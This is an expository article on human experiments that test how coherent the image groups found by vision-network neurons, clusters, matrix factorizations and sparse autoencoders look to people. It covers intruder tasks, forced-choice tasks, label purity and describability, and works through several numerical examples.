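# Human experiments on the coherence of image groups found by neural networks

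## Image groups found by neural networks, and how people can be asked about them

A vision network is a program that learns from many example images to turn the pixels of a picture into something useful, such as a label ("traffic light") or a compact numerical summary. No one specifies the visual patterns it comes to rely on, so researchers try to identify them by finding the photographs in a collection that activate one part of the network most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Sometimes the answer is clear, as with nine pictures of dog heads. Often it is less clear, and a researcher who looks for long enough will usually come up with some common feature. Experiments with human observers instead measure a group's coherence, which is how reliably people who know nothing about the network can recognize what the images share.

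### Activations, units and groups

A network processes an image in layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, then passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that image. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in the image, so one neuron (or channel) produces a map of activations, which researchers commonly average into a single number. A layer of 512 neurons then represents an image as a list of 512 numbers.

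One way to form an image group is to rank a large photo collection by how strongly each photo activates one neuron, then take the top images. These images share something, since each contains whatever raises the neuron's activation, but a person may not be able to see what it is. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used such top images as one of seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in the network InceptionV1 detect curves. The photos that activated these neurons strongly showed curves in the expected orientation, and those that activated them moderately showed poorer curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle.

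Images can be ranked by the activation of a single neuron or by any weighted combination of the activations in a layer, since each gives one number per image. Geometrically, a weighted combination is a direction in the space of activations. "Unit" refers to either a neuron or a learned direction.

Researchers study directions because many neurons respond to groups of images that don't clearly belong together. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property common to all three and concluded that there was none. A neuron that responds to unrelated things in this way is called polysemantic.

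The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked it out on very small networks. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, so it could hold at most *n* visual patterns if each needed its own. But a space of many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular. A network can therefore store far more patterns than it has neurons, though they interfere somewhat, because one active pattern looks like a faint trace of several others. This interference matters little when patterns are sparse, meaning that each occurs in few images, because two patterns then seldom occur together. In one experiment, a toy network had to store five patterns in two dimensions. When the patterns occurred often, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest.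 When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. With five directions in a plane, most cannot lie along either axis, so each neuron takes part in several patterns.

Researchers now dispute whether this happens in real vision networks. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network in which he and Olah first described it. He blames ordinary design faults that made the later layers overflow. After repairing them, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied language models and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated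 concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, their result concerns what a neuron adds to the output, while an image group shows what makes a neuron fire. Image groups still need to be tested on people, and the dispute, if anything, makes it more important to know whether the alternatives to neurons give groups that people find easier to understand.

### Three ways of making a group

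The simplest alternative is clustering. The k-means algorithm places *k* centres among the images' activation lists, assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats until little changes. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, used k-means to obtain 3,000 groups from MoCo, a network that learns without labels. An earlier method, ACE, cuts the images of one class into segments, clusters the segments' activations and then discards clusters that look like outliers, for instance those that come from a single image. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT* that clustering allows each segment to belong to only one cluster, so a picture of a cat on a car has to go with either the cats or the cars.

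CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, avoids this by non-negative matrix factorization. It takes all images to which the model assigns a given class, rightly or wrongly, cuts crops out of them and records the crops' activations in a table **A**, with one row per crop and one column per neuron. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the first:

**A** ≈ **UW**ᵀ, with no negative entries in **U** or **W**.

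Each column of **W** is a learned direction, with a weight for each neuron. Each row of **U** gives the amount of each direction in one crop. The algorithm adjusts **U** and **W** to minimize the sum of squared differences between **A** and **UW**ᵀ.

An invented example with four crops, three neurons and two concepts shows the effect. The "cat" direction is (1, 0, 1) and the "car" direction is (0, 1, 1), so the third neuron contributes to both.

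| Crop | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | "Cat" coefficient | "Car" coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Front of a car | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cat on a car bonnet | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cat behind a curtain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The neuron columns are **A**, and the last two columns are **U**. The third row, for example, is 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 5). Ranking the crops by neuron 3 puts the car, the cat on the bonnet and the cat's face at the top, mixing a car with cats. Ranking by the "cat" coefficient puts the three cats first and the car last. The cat on the bonnet counts towards both concepts, which would not be possible with clustering. People added the words "cat" and "car", since the algorithm returns only numbered columns.

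Real activations never fit so neatly, the factorization is generally not unique, and someone has to choose the number of directions. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) extracted ten directions from a layer's activations for the 300 images that most activated one of its neurons. Because negative numbers are not allowed, concepts can only add up and never cancel, and many coefficients fall to zero, so a few directions tend to account for each crop. Fel and colleagues can also split a concept into sub-concepts by applying the procedure again to its crops at an earlier layer.

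Sparse autoencoders serve the same purpose on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts a list of activations **x** into a much longer list **z** whose entries are almost all zero. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) writes the encoder as **z** = σ(**W**ₑₙ꜀ᵀ(**x** − **b**)) and the decoder, which reconstructs the original list, as **x̂** = **W**_decᵀ**z** + **b**. Here σ is a function that sets weak responses to zero, and **b** is a constant offset. Training minimises reconstruction error and either penalises the use of many entries or keeps only the *K* largest. Each entry of **z** has its own direction and its own group of top images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with ten times as many directions as the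 network layer had dimensions. This gave 7,680 directions for most of their models, of which only 38 could be active at any one place in an image.

This recipe does not involve people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out that a decomposition can have the three properties such autoencoders usually aim for and still consist of directions that mean nothing to a human observer. These properties are more directions than dimensions, directions nearly at right angles, and few directions active at once. The same problem applies to matrix factorization. The hope that its groups will be more coherent than those of single neurons needs to be tested with data.

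### Asking people

One way to collect human judgments is to show people a group of images and ask whether it looks meaningful. Some earlier studies did roughly this, with questions such as "do these images systematically describe a common visual concept?" Laina and colleagues object that the answers stay subjective even after averaging over several people. A generous observer can say yes to every group, or a strict one no, and there is no correct answer to check them against.

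Psychophysics, the branch of experimental psychology that measures how perception depends on the stimulus, offers a stricter procedure. The experimenter controls what the observer sees, requires a response on every trial, and knows in advance which response is correct. Laina and colleagues showed participants ten reference images from a group and two query images, one from the same group and one distractor from outside it, and asked which query fitted the group better. In this task, called a two-alternative forced choice, someone who has learned nothing about the group will be right about half the time, so accuracy well above 50% means that participants learned something about it from the reference images. The experimenter scores only the choice, whatever theory participants have about the group and whether or not they can put it into words.

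People's impressions of a unit can differ from their performance when tested on it. In 2026 experiments, Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe what a unit responds to and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Of six networks, DINOv2 drew the highest average confidence, 3.68. But in a separate task, where people had to click on the part of a new image where the unit responds, it scored lowest, 71 against 86 for the best network. Average confidence varied little between the networks, and six networks are too few to establish a general rule, but this is enough reason not to treat the impression that a group looks meaningful as a finding.

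### Five things that "meaningful" can mean

Much confusion about image groups comes from using one word for at least five different achievements, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

| Claim about the group or its unit | Typical task | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise the pattern | Find the one image that does not belong (intruder task) | How often they find it |
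| People extend it to new images | Choose the query image that fits the reference images, or click on the pattern in a new image | Correct choices, or clicks in the right region |
| People can name it | Write a short description | How well the words fit the images, or help someone else to sort new ones |
| People agree on the name | Describe the same group independently | How similar the descriptions are |
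| The model uses the unit | None for people: alter the unit's activation and record the model's output | How much the output changes |

People can easily do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. Suppose that a unit responds to grass and that its top nine images all show dogs on lawns. Observers will recognise "dogs on lawns" at once and will pick out a photograph of a kitchen as the intruder. But if they are then asked to choose between new images of a dog on a sofa and an empty lawn, many will wrongly choose the dog. A texture may be easy to follow from picture to picture but hard to put into words. Conversely, Laina and colleagues found groups for which a phrase like "low quality photo" taught people more than the examples did. Two observers can also write sensible but different descriptions of the same nine images, one about wheels and the other about roads.

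The fifth claim differs from the others because human agreement can neither support nor refute it. Fel and colleagues warn that the concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones a model uses to classify images, and that researchers who forget this risk confirmation bias. Colin and colleagues assessed coherence and importance to the model separately in their 2024 study. They defined coherence by the first two claims together, that people recognise a pattern in the top images and can carry it over to new ones. They calculated a unit's importance to the model by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the model's score for a class changes with that activation.

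### Why labels do not settle the matter

Human experiments are slow and cost money, so some methods instead compare a unit with labels from large datasets in which people have already marked what each image contains. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compares the places where a neuron is active with outlines that people have drawn around labelled objects, parts and textures. Klotz and colleagues also use annotations as a stand-in for human judgement. They measure how well the on-off pattern of a sparse autoencoder's unit across images matches the presence of an attribute such as a bird's striped belly.

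A good match is evidence that a unit responds to an attribute, but Klotz and colleagues stress that it is not proof, because the unit may instead respond to a background that happens to accompany the attribute. They therefore built pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, to check whether the unit's response changes with it. A poor match is harder to interpret. In one of their examples, "striped belly" is split between one unit for stripes and another for the belly region. Neither matches the label well, though people might quickly understand either one. A unit also cannot match well if it responds to something nobody annotated.

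Laina and colleagues computed each group's purity with respect to the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. Purity is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the group's labels to log 1,000, so it equals 1 when all images carry the same label. At 0.5, a group is as mixed as one spread evenly over about 32 labels. Groups with purity between 0.5 and 0.6 match the labels poorly, yet people who had seen ten examples from such a group picked the right query image in 96.5% of trials for groups from MoCo and 97.2% for groups from SeLa, another network trained without labels. For actual ImageNet classes the figure was 99.0%. The distractors in these trials were random images, which makes the task easy. When the distractor came from the most similar other group, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75% for most groups, pure or mixed. Labels are still of some use as a guide, since accuracy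 on the least pure SeLa groups, between 0.3 and 0.4, was only 71.8% even with random distractors. But over a wide middle range of purity, people readily learn groups that no label describes. SeLa, for instance, separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, which share one ImageNet label.

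## Finding the image that does not belong

To test whether a group's images visibly share something, an experimenter can draw *k* images from the group and one image, the intruder, from another source, shuffle them, and ask an observer which one does not belong. If the group has an obvious common feature, the intruder is the image that lacks it. If the group has none, the observer can only guess, and is right with probability 1/(*k* + 1), which is 20% for *k* = 4 and about 17% for *k* = 5.

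### From word lists to pieces of images

The task comes from research on text. A topic model is a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents, such as "film, theater, director, stage", and describes each document as a mixture of these topics. Researchers usually judged such models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and assumed that the topics meant something to people. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, since people might reject a generally rare word just for being rare. The intruder is easy to spot when the other words clearly belong together, like an apple among five farm animals and pets, but hard to spot in a list like "car, teacher, platypus, agile,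 blue, Zaire", where any word could be the odd one.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers answered each question, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to appear together, predicted unseen text best in most cases, but people found the intruder least often in its topics. Overall, better prediction went with slightly lower human scores. A model can evidently predict text well using topics that people struggle to make sense of, so researchers have to measure prediction and human understanding separately.

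Two details of this study also matter for images. In early trials, workers needed encyclopedic knowledge to succeed, so Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns. A low score can therefore reflect what the observers know. In addition, one topic contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, though it was one of the topic's own words. If a group has no theme, people guess and the score stays near chance. A score far below chance suggests that the group has a theme but one member breaks it. To tell these cases apart, experimenters need to record which wrong answer people gave.

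Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) adapted the task to images in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, which introduced the clustering method ACE. They applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in the network Inception-V3 and showed 30 participants six image segments at a time. Fifteen questions used ACE's groups and fifteen used groups that people had labelled by hand. Participants found the intruder in 99% of the ACE questions (14.9 out of 15) and 97% of the hand-labelled ones (14.6 out of 15). The intruders were easy to spot in both kinds of group, but the scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have shown a difference in quality between them. ACE's slightly higher score is therefore no reason to think its groups were better.

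In a second experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people four segments of one concept and four random segments from images of the same class, and asked which set was more meaningful. People chose the concept 95.6% of the time and described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% of the descriptions came from the two most common words. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These people were probably looking at the same thing and differed over how narrowly to describe it, which an intruder task would not reveal.

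The results were less extreme in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, where Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) looked for learned directions in the same network. Their method first uses singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in a layer's activations as possible. It keeps the directions that most affect the model's output for a class, then clusters the images that activate each one and splits the direction if the images form separate clusters. For example, one direction for the class "police van" responded to dogs as well as parts of vans, so the method split it in two.

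The 30 participants saw concept masks, which show only the pixels where the concept's activation is in the top fifth for that image. Each of the ten questions showed five masks, and participants tried to pick the one that came from a different concept than the other four. Their average accuracy was 88%, compared with 20% by chance. This leaves more room for differences than ACE's 99%, but ten questions cover only a small part of what a network contains.

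Graziani and colleagues also asked participants to name concepts after seeing masks from three images, and report that everyone labelled all of them accurately. An algorithm's concept has no official name, so someone has to decide what counts as accurate. Finally, participants said whether they agreed with labels that others had given. Agreement exceeded 91% on every question and was lowest for dog breeds, where people disputed which animal the mask showed. These figures are much higher than the 56% in the ACE experiment, but accepting someone else's label is easier than coming up with the same one independently.

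De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) used the intruder task in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* to compare their image classifier, which learns its own concepts and bases its predictions on them, with an earlier one called BotCL. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions across three tasks, half of them about each model. In the intruder task, they saw five images, and accuracy was up to 25% higher for the new model's concepts. The gap was larger, up to 64%, when participants instead chose an image to complete a group.

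Participants who could not decide on an intruder could answer "None", which counted as wrong. A random guess would be right about one time in five, so the score depends partly on people's willingness to guess. This matters less for comparing the two models here, since the same people judged both, than for comparing scores across studies.

Some of the newest image studies ask people to find a match instead of an intruder. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw examples of a concept and chose which of four marked regions in a new image corresponded to it, or "None of the above", so the chance level was 25% or lower. They were right 69% of the time for concepts from the new method, and 60% and 52% of the time for concepts from two rival methods. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, all from the same class. The wrong answers in both studies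 are fairly similar to the right one, whereas in an intruder test the experimenter can make the intruder as different as they like.

### The same group against different intruders

ACE sometimes splits what people would call one concept into several groups. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of ocean surface, which it split into calm, wavy and shiny. A hypothetical calculation shows what happens when the intruder comes from another group of the same concept.

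Suppose four photos from the calm group have roughness 1, 2, 3 and 5 on a scale from 0 (flat water) to 10 (a storm). The difference between two sea photos is the gap in their roughness, and a photo of a car wheel differs from every sea photo by 20. The observer adds up each photo's differences from the other four and picks the photo with the highest total.

| Intruder | Intruder's total | Highest total in the group | Observer picks |
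|---|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | 80 | 29 | The intruder |
| Rough sea (8) | 21 | 14 | The intruder |
| Choppy sea (6) | 13 | 12 | The intruder, barely |
| Light swell (4) | 7 | 10 | A photo from the group |

The four calm photos are the same in every row. They look perfectly coherent when the added image is the wheel, but when it is the light swell, the observer picks one of the four as the image that does not belong. Real observers are less exact, so they would be more or less guessing when the difference is between 13 and 12.

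The opposite error, passing a loose group, is just as easy to produce. Four sea photos with a roughness of 0, 3, 6 and 10 range from flat calm to a storm. With the wheel as the intruder, its total is again 80 and the highest total in the group is only 41, so this loose group passes as easily as the tight one. The score depends both on how alike the group's images are and on how far away the intruder is, and a distant intruder makes the likeness within the group almost irrelevant.

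Participants in a related task by Laina and colleagues showed the same effect, doing far worse when the distractor came from the most similar other group.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used two kinds of intruder in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a study of sparse autoencoders for text. In their standard task, four passages activate a unit and the intruder activates only other units. They did this task themselves on 56 units and averaged 65% accuracy, where chance was 20%. They then gave a language model a version in which all five passages activated the same unit, but the intruder activated it more strongly or more weakly than the rest. The model's accuracy was near chance when the strengths were close, and reached only 51% even when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest.

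In this second version, chance accuracy is the good result for a unit that detects one thing that is either present or absent, because all five passages contain it. In the standard version, the same score would mean that the unit makes no sense to the observer. Interpreting an intruder score therefore requires knowing where the intruders came from, which studies do not always report. Ghorbani and colleagues say only that the odd image was "conceptually different from the rest". If most of their intruders were as distant as the car wheel, a score of 99% is unremarkable. Graziani and colleagues took theirs at random from another concept. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes how Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with intruders from a different concept in the same class, so participants could not succeed just by spotting the crop from a different kind of scene.

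The source of the intruder can also bias a comparison between methods. Chang and colleagues suspected this bias affected the correlated topic model, since some of its intruders may have come from topics closely related to the one under test. The problem would be worse in an experiment that always took the intruder from the most similar other group produced by the same method. The questions would then be harder for a method that divides "sea" into calm, wavy and shiny than for one that keeps a single broad group, even though the narrower groups are tighter. To avoid this, experimenters can take the intruders for all methods from a common pool, or choose intruders that are about equally similar to the groups they are added to.

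Random intruders can still show whether a group has any visible theme, which is useful for a neuron that might have none. But they can't show that the theme is narrow, or that people could tell the group from its neighbours. Researchers on topic models ran into a similar limit. Morstatter and Liu (2016) argued in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models* that coherence needed its own measure, and reported that theirs captured a different aspect of topics from existing measures.

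### High scores for poor groups

Even a polysemantic unit can do well. Imagine a neuron whose top images are half cat faces and half car fronts, and an intruder that resembles neither, say a teapot. The experimenter draws four images at random from the neuron's group, and the observer picks whichever image has no partner, guessing if there are several. There are three possible draws:

- All four images show the same thing (probability 1/8). Only the teapot has no partner, so the observer is right.
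- Two are cats and two are cars (3/8). The teapot is again the only image without a partner.
- Three are of one kind and one is of the other (1/2). The teapot and the lone image both lack a partner, so the observer is right half the time.

For a unit that responds to two unrelated things, the expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4 = 75%. With three equally common themes, it is still 56%. Showing more images makes the problem worse, because a lone cat or car becomes rarer. In a six-image task, with five images from the two-theme group, expected accuracy rises to 84%.

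Given these figures, an average can be misleading. A mean of 88% on five-image questions could arise if every concept had some minor flaw, or if half the concepts were perfect and the other half each combined two unrelated themes (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 75% = 87.5%). The study by Graziani and colleagues gives no evidence for the second explanation, and its clustering step is meant to prevent it. Scores for individual concepts would help distinguish the two explanations. So would the wrong answers, which for a two-theme group should mostly be the only image from one of the themes.

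Near-duplicates are a more extreme case. Five frames from the same second of film, or five overlapping crops of one photo, would make the intruder obvious and yield a perfect score, but the observer would learn only that the five images look alike. ACE gives some protection by excluding clusters that come from a single photo. However, it cuts each photo into segments three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so a group can still contain a larger and a smaller version of the same patch of asphalt. Allowing only one crop per photo would prevent that, but a group could still contain near-identical photos.

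The intruder may also stand out for a reason unrelated to the concept. A small segment looks blurred beside the others when a method enlarges it to their size, and a mask with a ragged outline stands out among four compact ones. In a sample question from De Santis and colleagues, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a correct answer does not show which difference the participant noticed.

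Experimenters can match intruders to the group in sharpness and crop size, but colour is harder to control because the unit may be responding to it. The model of De Santis and colleagues learned 15 concepts from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. One concept groups animals and objects on dark backgrounds, and another groups animals on light ones. Removing differences in brightness from a test of these two concepts would remove the concepts themselves. *DisParQ* avoids part of the problem by taking all four regions from the same photo, so the photo's overall lighting and sharpness cannot reveal the answer.

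Finally, the choice of images from the group itself can inflate scores. De Santis and colleagues took theirs from the seven images that activate each concept most strongly, where a common theme is likely to be clearest. Paulo and Belrose instead sampled passages from the whole range of activation strengths. Their accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations, 13 points above their average over the full range.

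## Learning a group from examples or from a description

People can solve an intruder task by comparing the images in front of them, so an experimenter has to test them on new images to find out whether they have learned something that carries over. Laina and colleagues built their 2020 study around this test. They treated the observer as a classifier and scored people as one would score a program that learns to sort images from a few examples. They could then replace the examples with a written description to see how much of the group can be conveyed in words.

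### Coherence as the probability of a correct choice

In this study, a group is any subset of a larger image collection. Suppose a network has learned a function φ that gives either 1 or 0 for every image *x*. The group is then

G = {x : φ(x) = 1}.

With clustering, φ(x) is 1 for the images in one particular cluster. With a neuron, it is 1 when the activation exceeds some threshold. Nothing here requires the images to look alike. The group's coherence is the probability that a person answers a question about it correctly:

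C(G) = P[ h(R, q₁, q₂) = z ].

- R is the set of reference images, drawn at random from G.
- q₁ and q₂ are the two query images, in the order in which the observer sees them. One is a member of G that is not in R, and the other comes from outside G.
- z is the position of the member, 1 or 2, and a coin toss decides it.
- h is an observer picked at random from a pool, and h(R, q₁, q₂) is the position that this person chooses.

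The probability covers all these random draws, so C(G) is the accuracy that randomly chosen people would reach over infinitely many questions about the group. Remembering the reference images doesn't help, because the correct query is never among them.

The formula does not specify where the outside image comes from, which matters as much here as in an intruder task. Laina and colleagues therefore measured coherence both with random distractors and with distractors from the most similar other group. To find that group, they averaged the network's activation lists over each group's images to get its centre α(G), then chose the group G′ with the smallest distance |α(G) − α(G′)|.

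The groups came from SeLa, which sorts images into 3,000 groups as part of its training, and from the k-means clusters of MoCo. The study tested ten groups from each network in each of seven purity bands, 140 groups in all. Each group had 20 questions with ten reference images each, and three paid online workers answered each question, so each network's score in a band is based on 600 answers. The 20 ImageNet classes on which workers scored 99.0% served as a check. They included zebras, king penguins and manhole covers, which are easy to tell apart from random photos. The high score shows that the workers understood the task, but other human-made classes may be harder to learn.

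The formula also allows a group to have more than one theme. Take again the imaginary neuron that responds equally often to cat faces and car fronts, which would score 75% in a five-image intruder task. Ten reference images will almost always include both themes, since the chance that all ten show the same one is 1 in 512. If the distractors are unrelated to either theme, an observer who picks whichever query resembles any of the references will be right about 99.95% of the time. A high score therefore cannot rule out a polysemantic unit.

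### Purity and what people learn

The entropy in the purity formula, 1 − H / log 1,000, is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a group's images with ImageNet label *i*.

Suppose a group has eight photos of babies, four labelled "bassinet", two "crib", one "bib" and one "diaper". With logarithms to base 2, H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75. Since log 1,000 is 9.97, the purity is 1 − 1.75 / 9.97 = 0.82. The group counts as mixed because ImageNet has no label for babies. SeLa produced a real group like this, with "bassinet" as its most common label, and people learn it easily even though its purity is only intermediate.

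Purity also doesn't depend on how similar the labels are. A group split evenly between admiral and monarch butterflies has a purity of 0.90, and so does one split evenly between admirals and plungers. At the low end of the scale, a purity between 0.3 and 0.4 corresponds to an even mixture of roughly 63 to 126 labels.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices for SeLa's groups. The last two columns are for people who read a description instead of seeing examples.

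| Purity | Examples, random distractor | Examples, similar distractor | Description written by a person | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 95.3 | 93.3 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 |

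With random distractors, accuracy jumps between the first band and the second, and it is above 97% at purities of 0.5 and higher. If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of 71.8% means they knew it on about 44% of the questions, compared with 98% for the ImageNet classes. Many groups in the lowest band consist of blurry or grainy photos. People were much more accurate on MoCo's groups in the same band, at 89.8%, so low purity alone doesn't make a group hard to learn.

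### Where one group ends and the next begins

Accuracy drops to 55–72% for SeLa and 57–75% for MoCo when the distractors are similar, and the drop affects even groups with a purity above 0.9. The three people who answered the same question often disagreed, which suggests guesswork more than a shared wrong idea. Both methods divide images from 1,000 labelled classes into 3,000 groups, so a group's nearest neighbour often shows the same kind of thing.

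A coherent group can score poorly with similar distractors if its boundary is arbitrary. Suppose someone splits a coherent group of sleeping dog photos into two halves at random. Each half still shows sleeping dogs, so people can tell its members from random photos. But they can't tell the two halves apart, so accuracy with similar distractors drops to 50%. Laina and colleagues therefore warn against using scores with similar distractors alone to measure coherence.

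They did not run such a test on ImageNet classes, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Human-made classes also have close neighbours, such as related breeds of dog, and untrained workers might do no better on those.

Some of the divisions between groups follow visible differences. SeLa has two groups of snow leopards, one mostly of portraits and the other of whole animals. Both networks tend to group dogs by fur, surroundings, activity or pose, and much less by breed. SeLa's and MoCo's groups also resemble each other more than either set resembles the ImageNet classes. On a scale where 100 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance, SeLa and MoCo score 44.0 with each other, compared with 40.7 and 37.3 respectively with ImageNet. This also holds when MoCo's images are divided into 1,000 clusters instead of 3,000, although on a second index of similarity SeLa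 is then closer to ImageNet than to MoCo. Because the two networks were trained differently, they would be unlikely to agree this well if every division were accidental.

In a follow-up without human observers, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, looked for labels that could account for the cuts. An ordinary probe is a simple model that predicts a label from a network's activations. Theirs runs the other way and predicts an image's group from all its labels together. The score rests on mutual information,

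I = H(group) − H(group | labels),

which is the uncertainty about an image's group minus the uncertainty that remains once the labels are known. Working from all the labels at once lets the probe pick up combinations. A network may have a group for red apples without having a separate one for red things.

Since ImageNet gives each photo only one label, the follow-up added labels for objects, scenes, materials and textures, most of them predicted by other trained models. Two groups from a later version of MoCo both fitted the ImageNet label "French horn", and the probe often confused them. Adding labels such as "person" made the probe much better at telling them apart, so the division that had looked arbitrary was apparently between horns with players and horns without. For the original MoCo, ImageNet labels alone gave a score of 47.7 out of 100, and adding either scene or material labels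 raised it by 2.9 points. Extra labels therefore explain some of the divisions, but on this evidence not most of them. The method also can't account for a difference that none of its labels covers, however obvious it would be to a person.

People don't agree on how to divide up images, either. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), 20 participants organised a collection of images into their own concepts. About 60% of the concepts came from only one person, and the most popular, "male" and "female", appeared in 15 and 14 of the participants' maps. So there is no single human division against which a network's could be judged wrong. It seems fairer to test whether people can learn a network's division once they have seen it, which would require showing them examples from both sides. Laina and colleagues showed ten examples of the group and none of the neighbouring group, so their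 participants couldn't know which small differences mattered.

### Replacing the examples with a sentence

To measure what they call describability, Laina and colleagues kept the query images and replaced the reference images R with a description D:

C(G, D) = P[ h(D, q₁, q₂) = z ].

Each person could answer only one question per group per day, so that they wouldn't learn the group from the queries. A low score may mean that the group is incoherent or that the description is poor. A description can be accurate but useless, as "organism" is for many groups.

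Workers were usually slightly less accurate with descriptions than with examples. For the 20 ImageNet classes, where the description was the class name, accuracy was 95.6% with descriptions and 99.0% with examples. Workers may not have known what some of the names referred to. For example, the class "admiral" is a kind of butterfly, but a worker could have taken it to mean a naval officer.

In SeLa's lowest purity band, however, people got 84.2% right from a description and only 71.8% from examples, a gap too large to be explained by chance in the answers. A description may help by naming a feature that people would otherwise overlook. In the "low quality photo" groups, for example, someone who sees ten grainy photos of different things will probably look for an object that they share, while the phrase directs attention to the grain.

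Research on teaching supports this explanation. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, had pairs of people play a game with coloured shapes, some worth a point and others worth minus one. The teacher knew the values and either sent written messages, which could state the rule directly, or demonstrated by collecting shapes while the learner watched. After ten rounds, learners who had received messages knew more of the values, and their advantage was greater when the rule was more complex. Those who had only watched had to infer the rule, and they tended to settle on one simpler than the true one. For instance, if they saw mostly triangles collected, they might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was.

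The comparison with image groups is loose because the teachers chose what to demonstrate, whereas the ten reference images were drawn at random. In MoCo's lowest band, people did better with examples (89.8%) than with descriptions (78.3%), the opposite of the result in SeLa. Each band has only ten groups, so a few groups of grainy photos could account for the advantage of descriptions in SeLa. The safest conclusion is that a person who fails to learn a group from ten images may still be able to learn it in another way.

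High describability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a vague description is enough when the distractor is a random photo. This is clearest for the automatic descriptions. Laina and colleagues produced these by running a captioning program on every image and choosing, for each group, the caption most similar to the group's other captions and least similar to those of other groups. People did almost as well with these as with human descriptions, and did better with them in MoCo's lowest band (83.7% against 78.3%). But the 3,000 SeLa groups received only 2,136 different captions, and 27 groups share "biological species perched on a branch". A reader could use that caption to reject a photo of a plunger, but not to tell the 27 groups apart.

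Laina and colleagues also tested how much the vagueness of the descriptions matters. They entered each automatic description into an image search engine, took ten of the images it returned and checked which group SeLa assigned them to. SeLa assigned only 7.9% of the images to the group that the description came from. Yet in 91% of comparisons, it gave an image found with a group's description a higher probability of belonging to that group than an image found for another group. For the groups in the human experiments, human descriptions led to the right group 18.4% of the time and automatic ones 12.6%. Guessing among 3,000 groups would almost never succeed, so the descriptions convey some information about a group, but they are far from identifying it.

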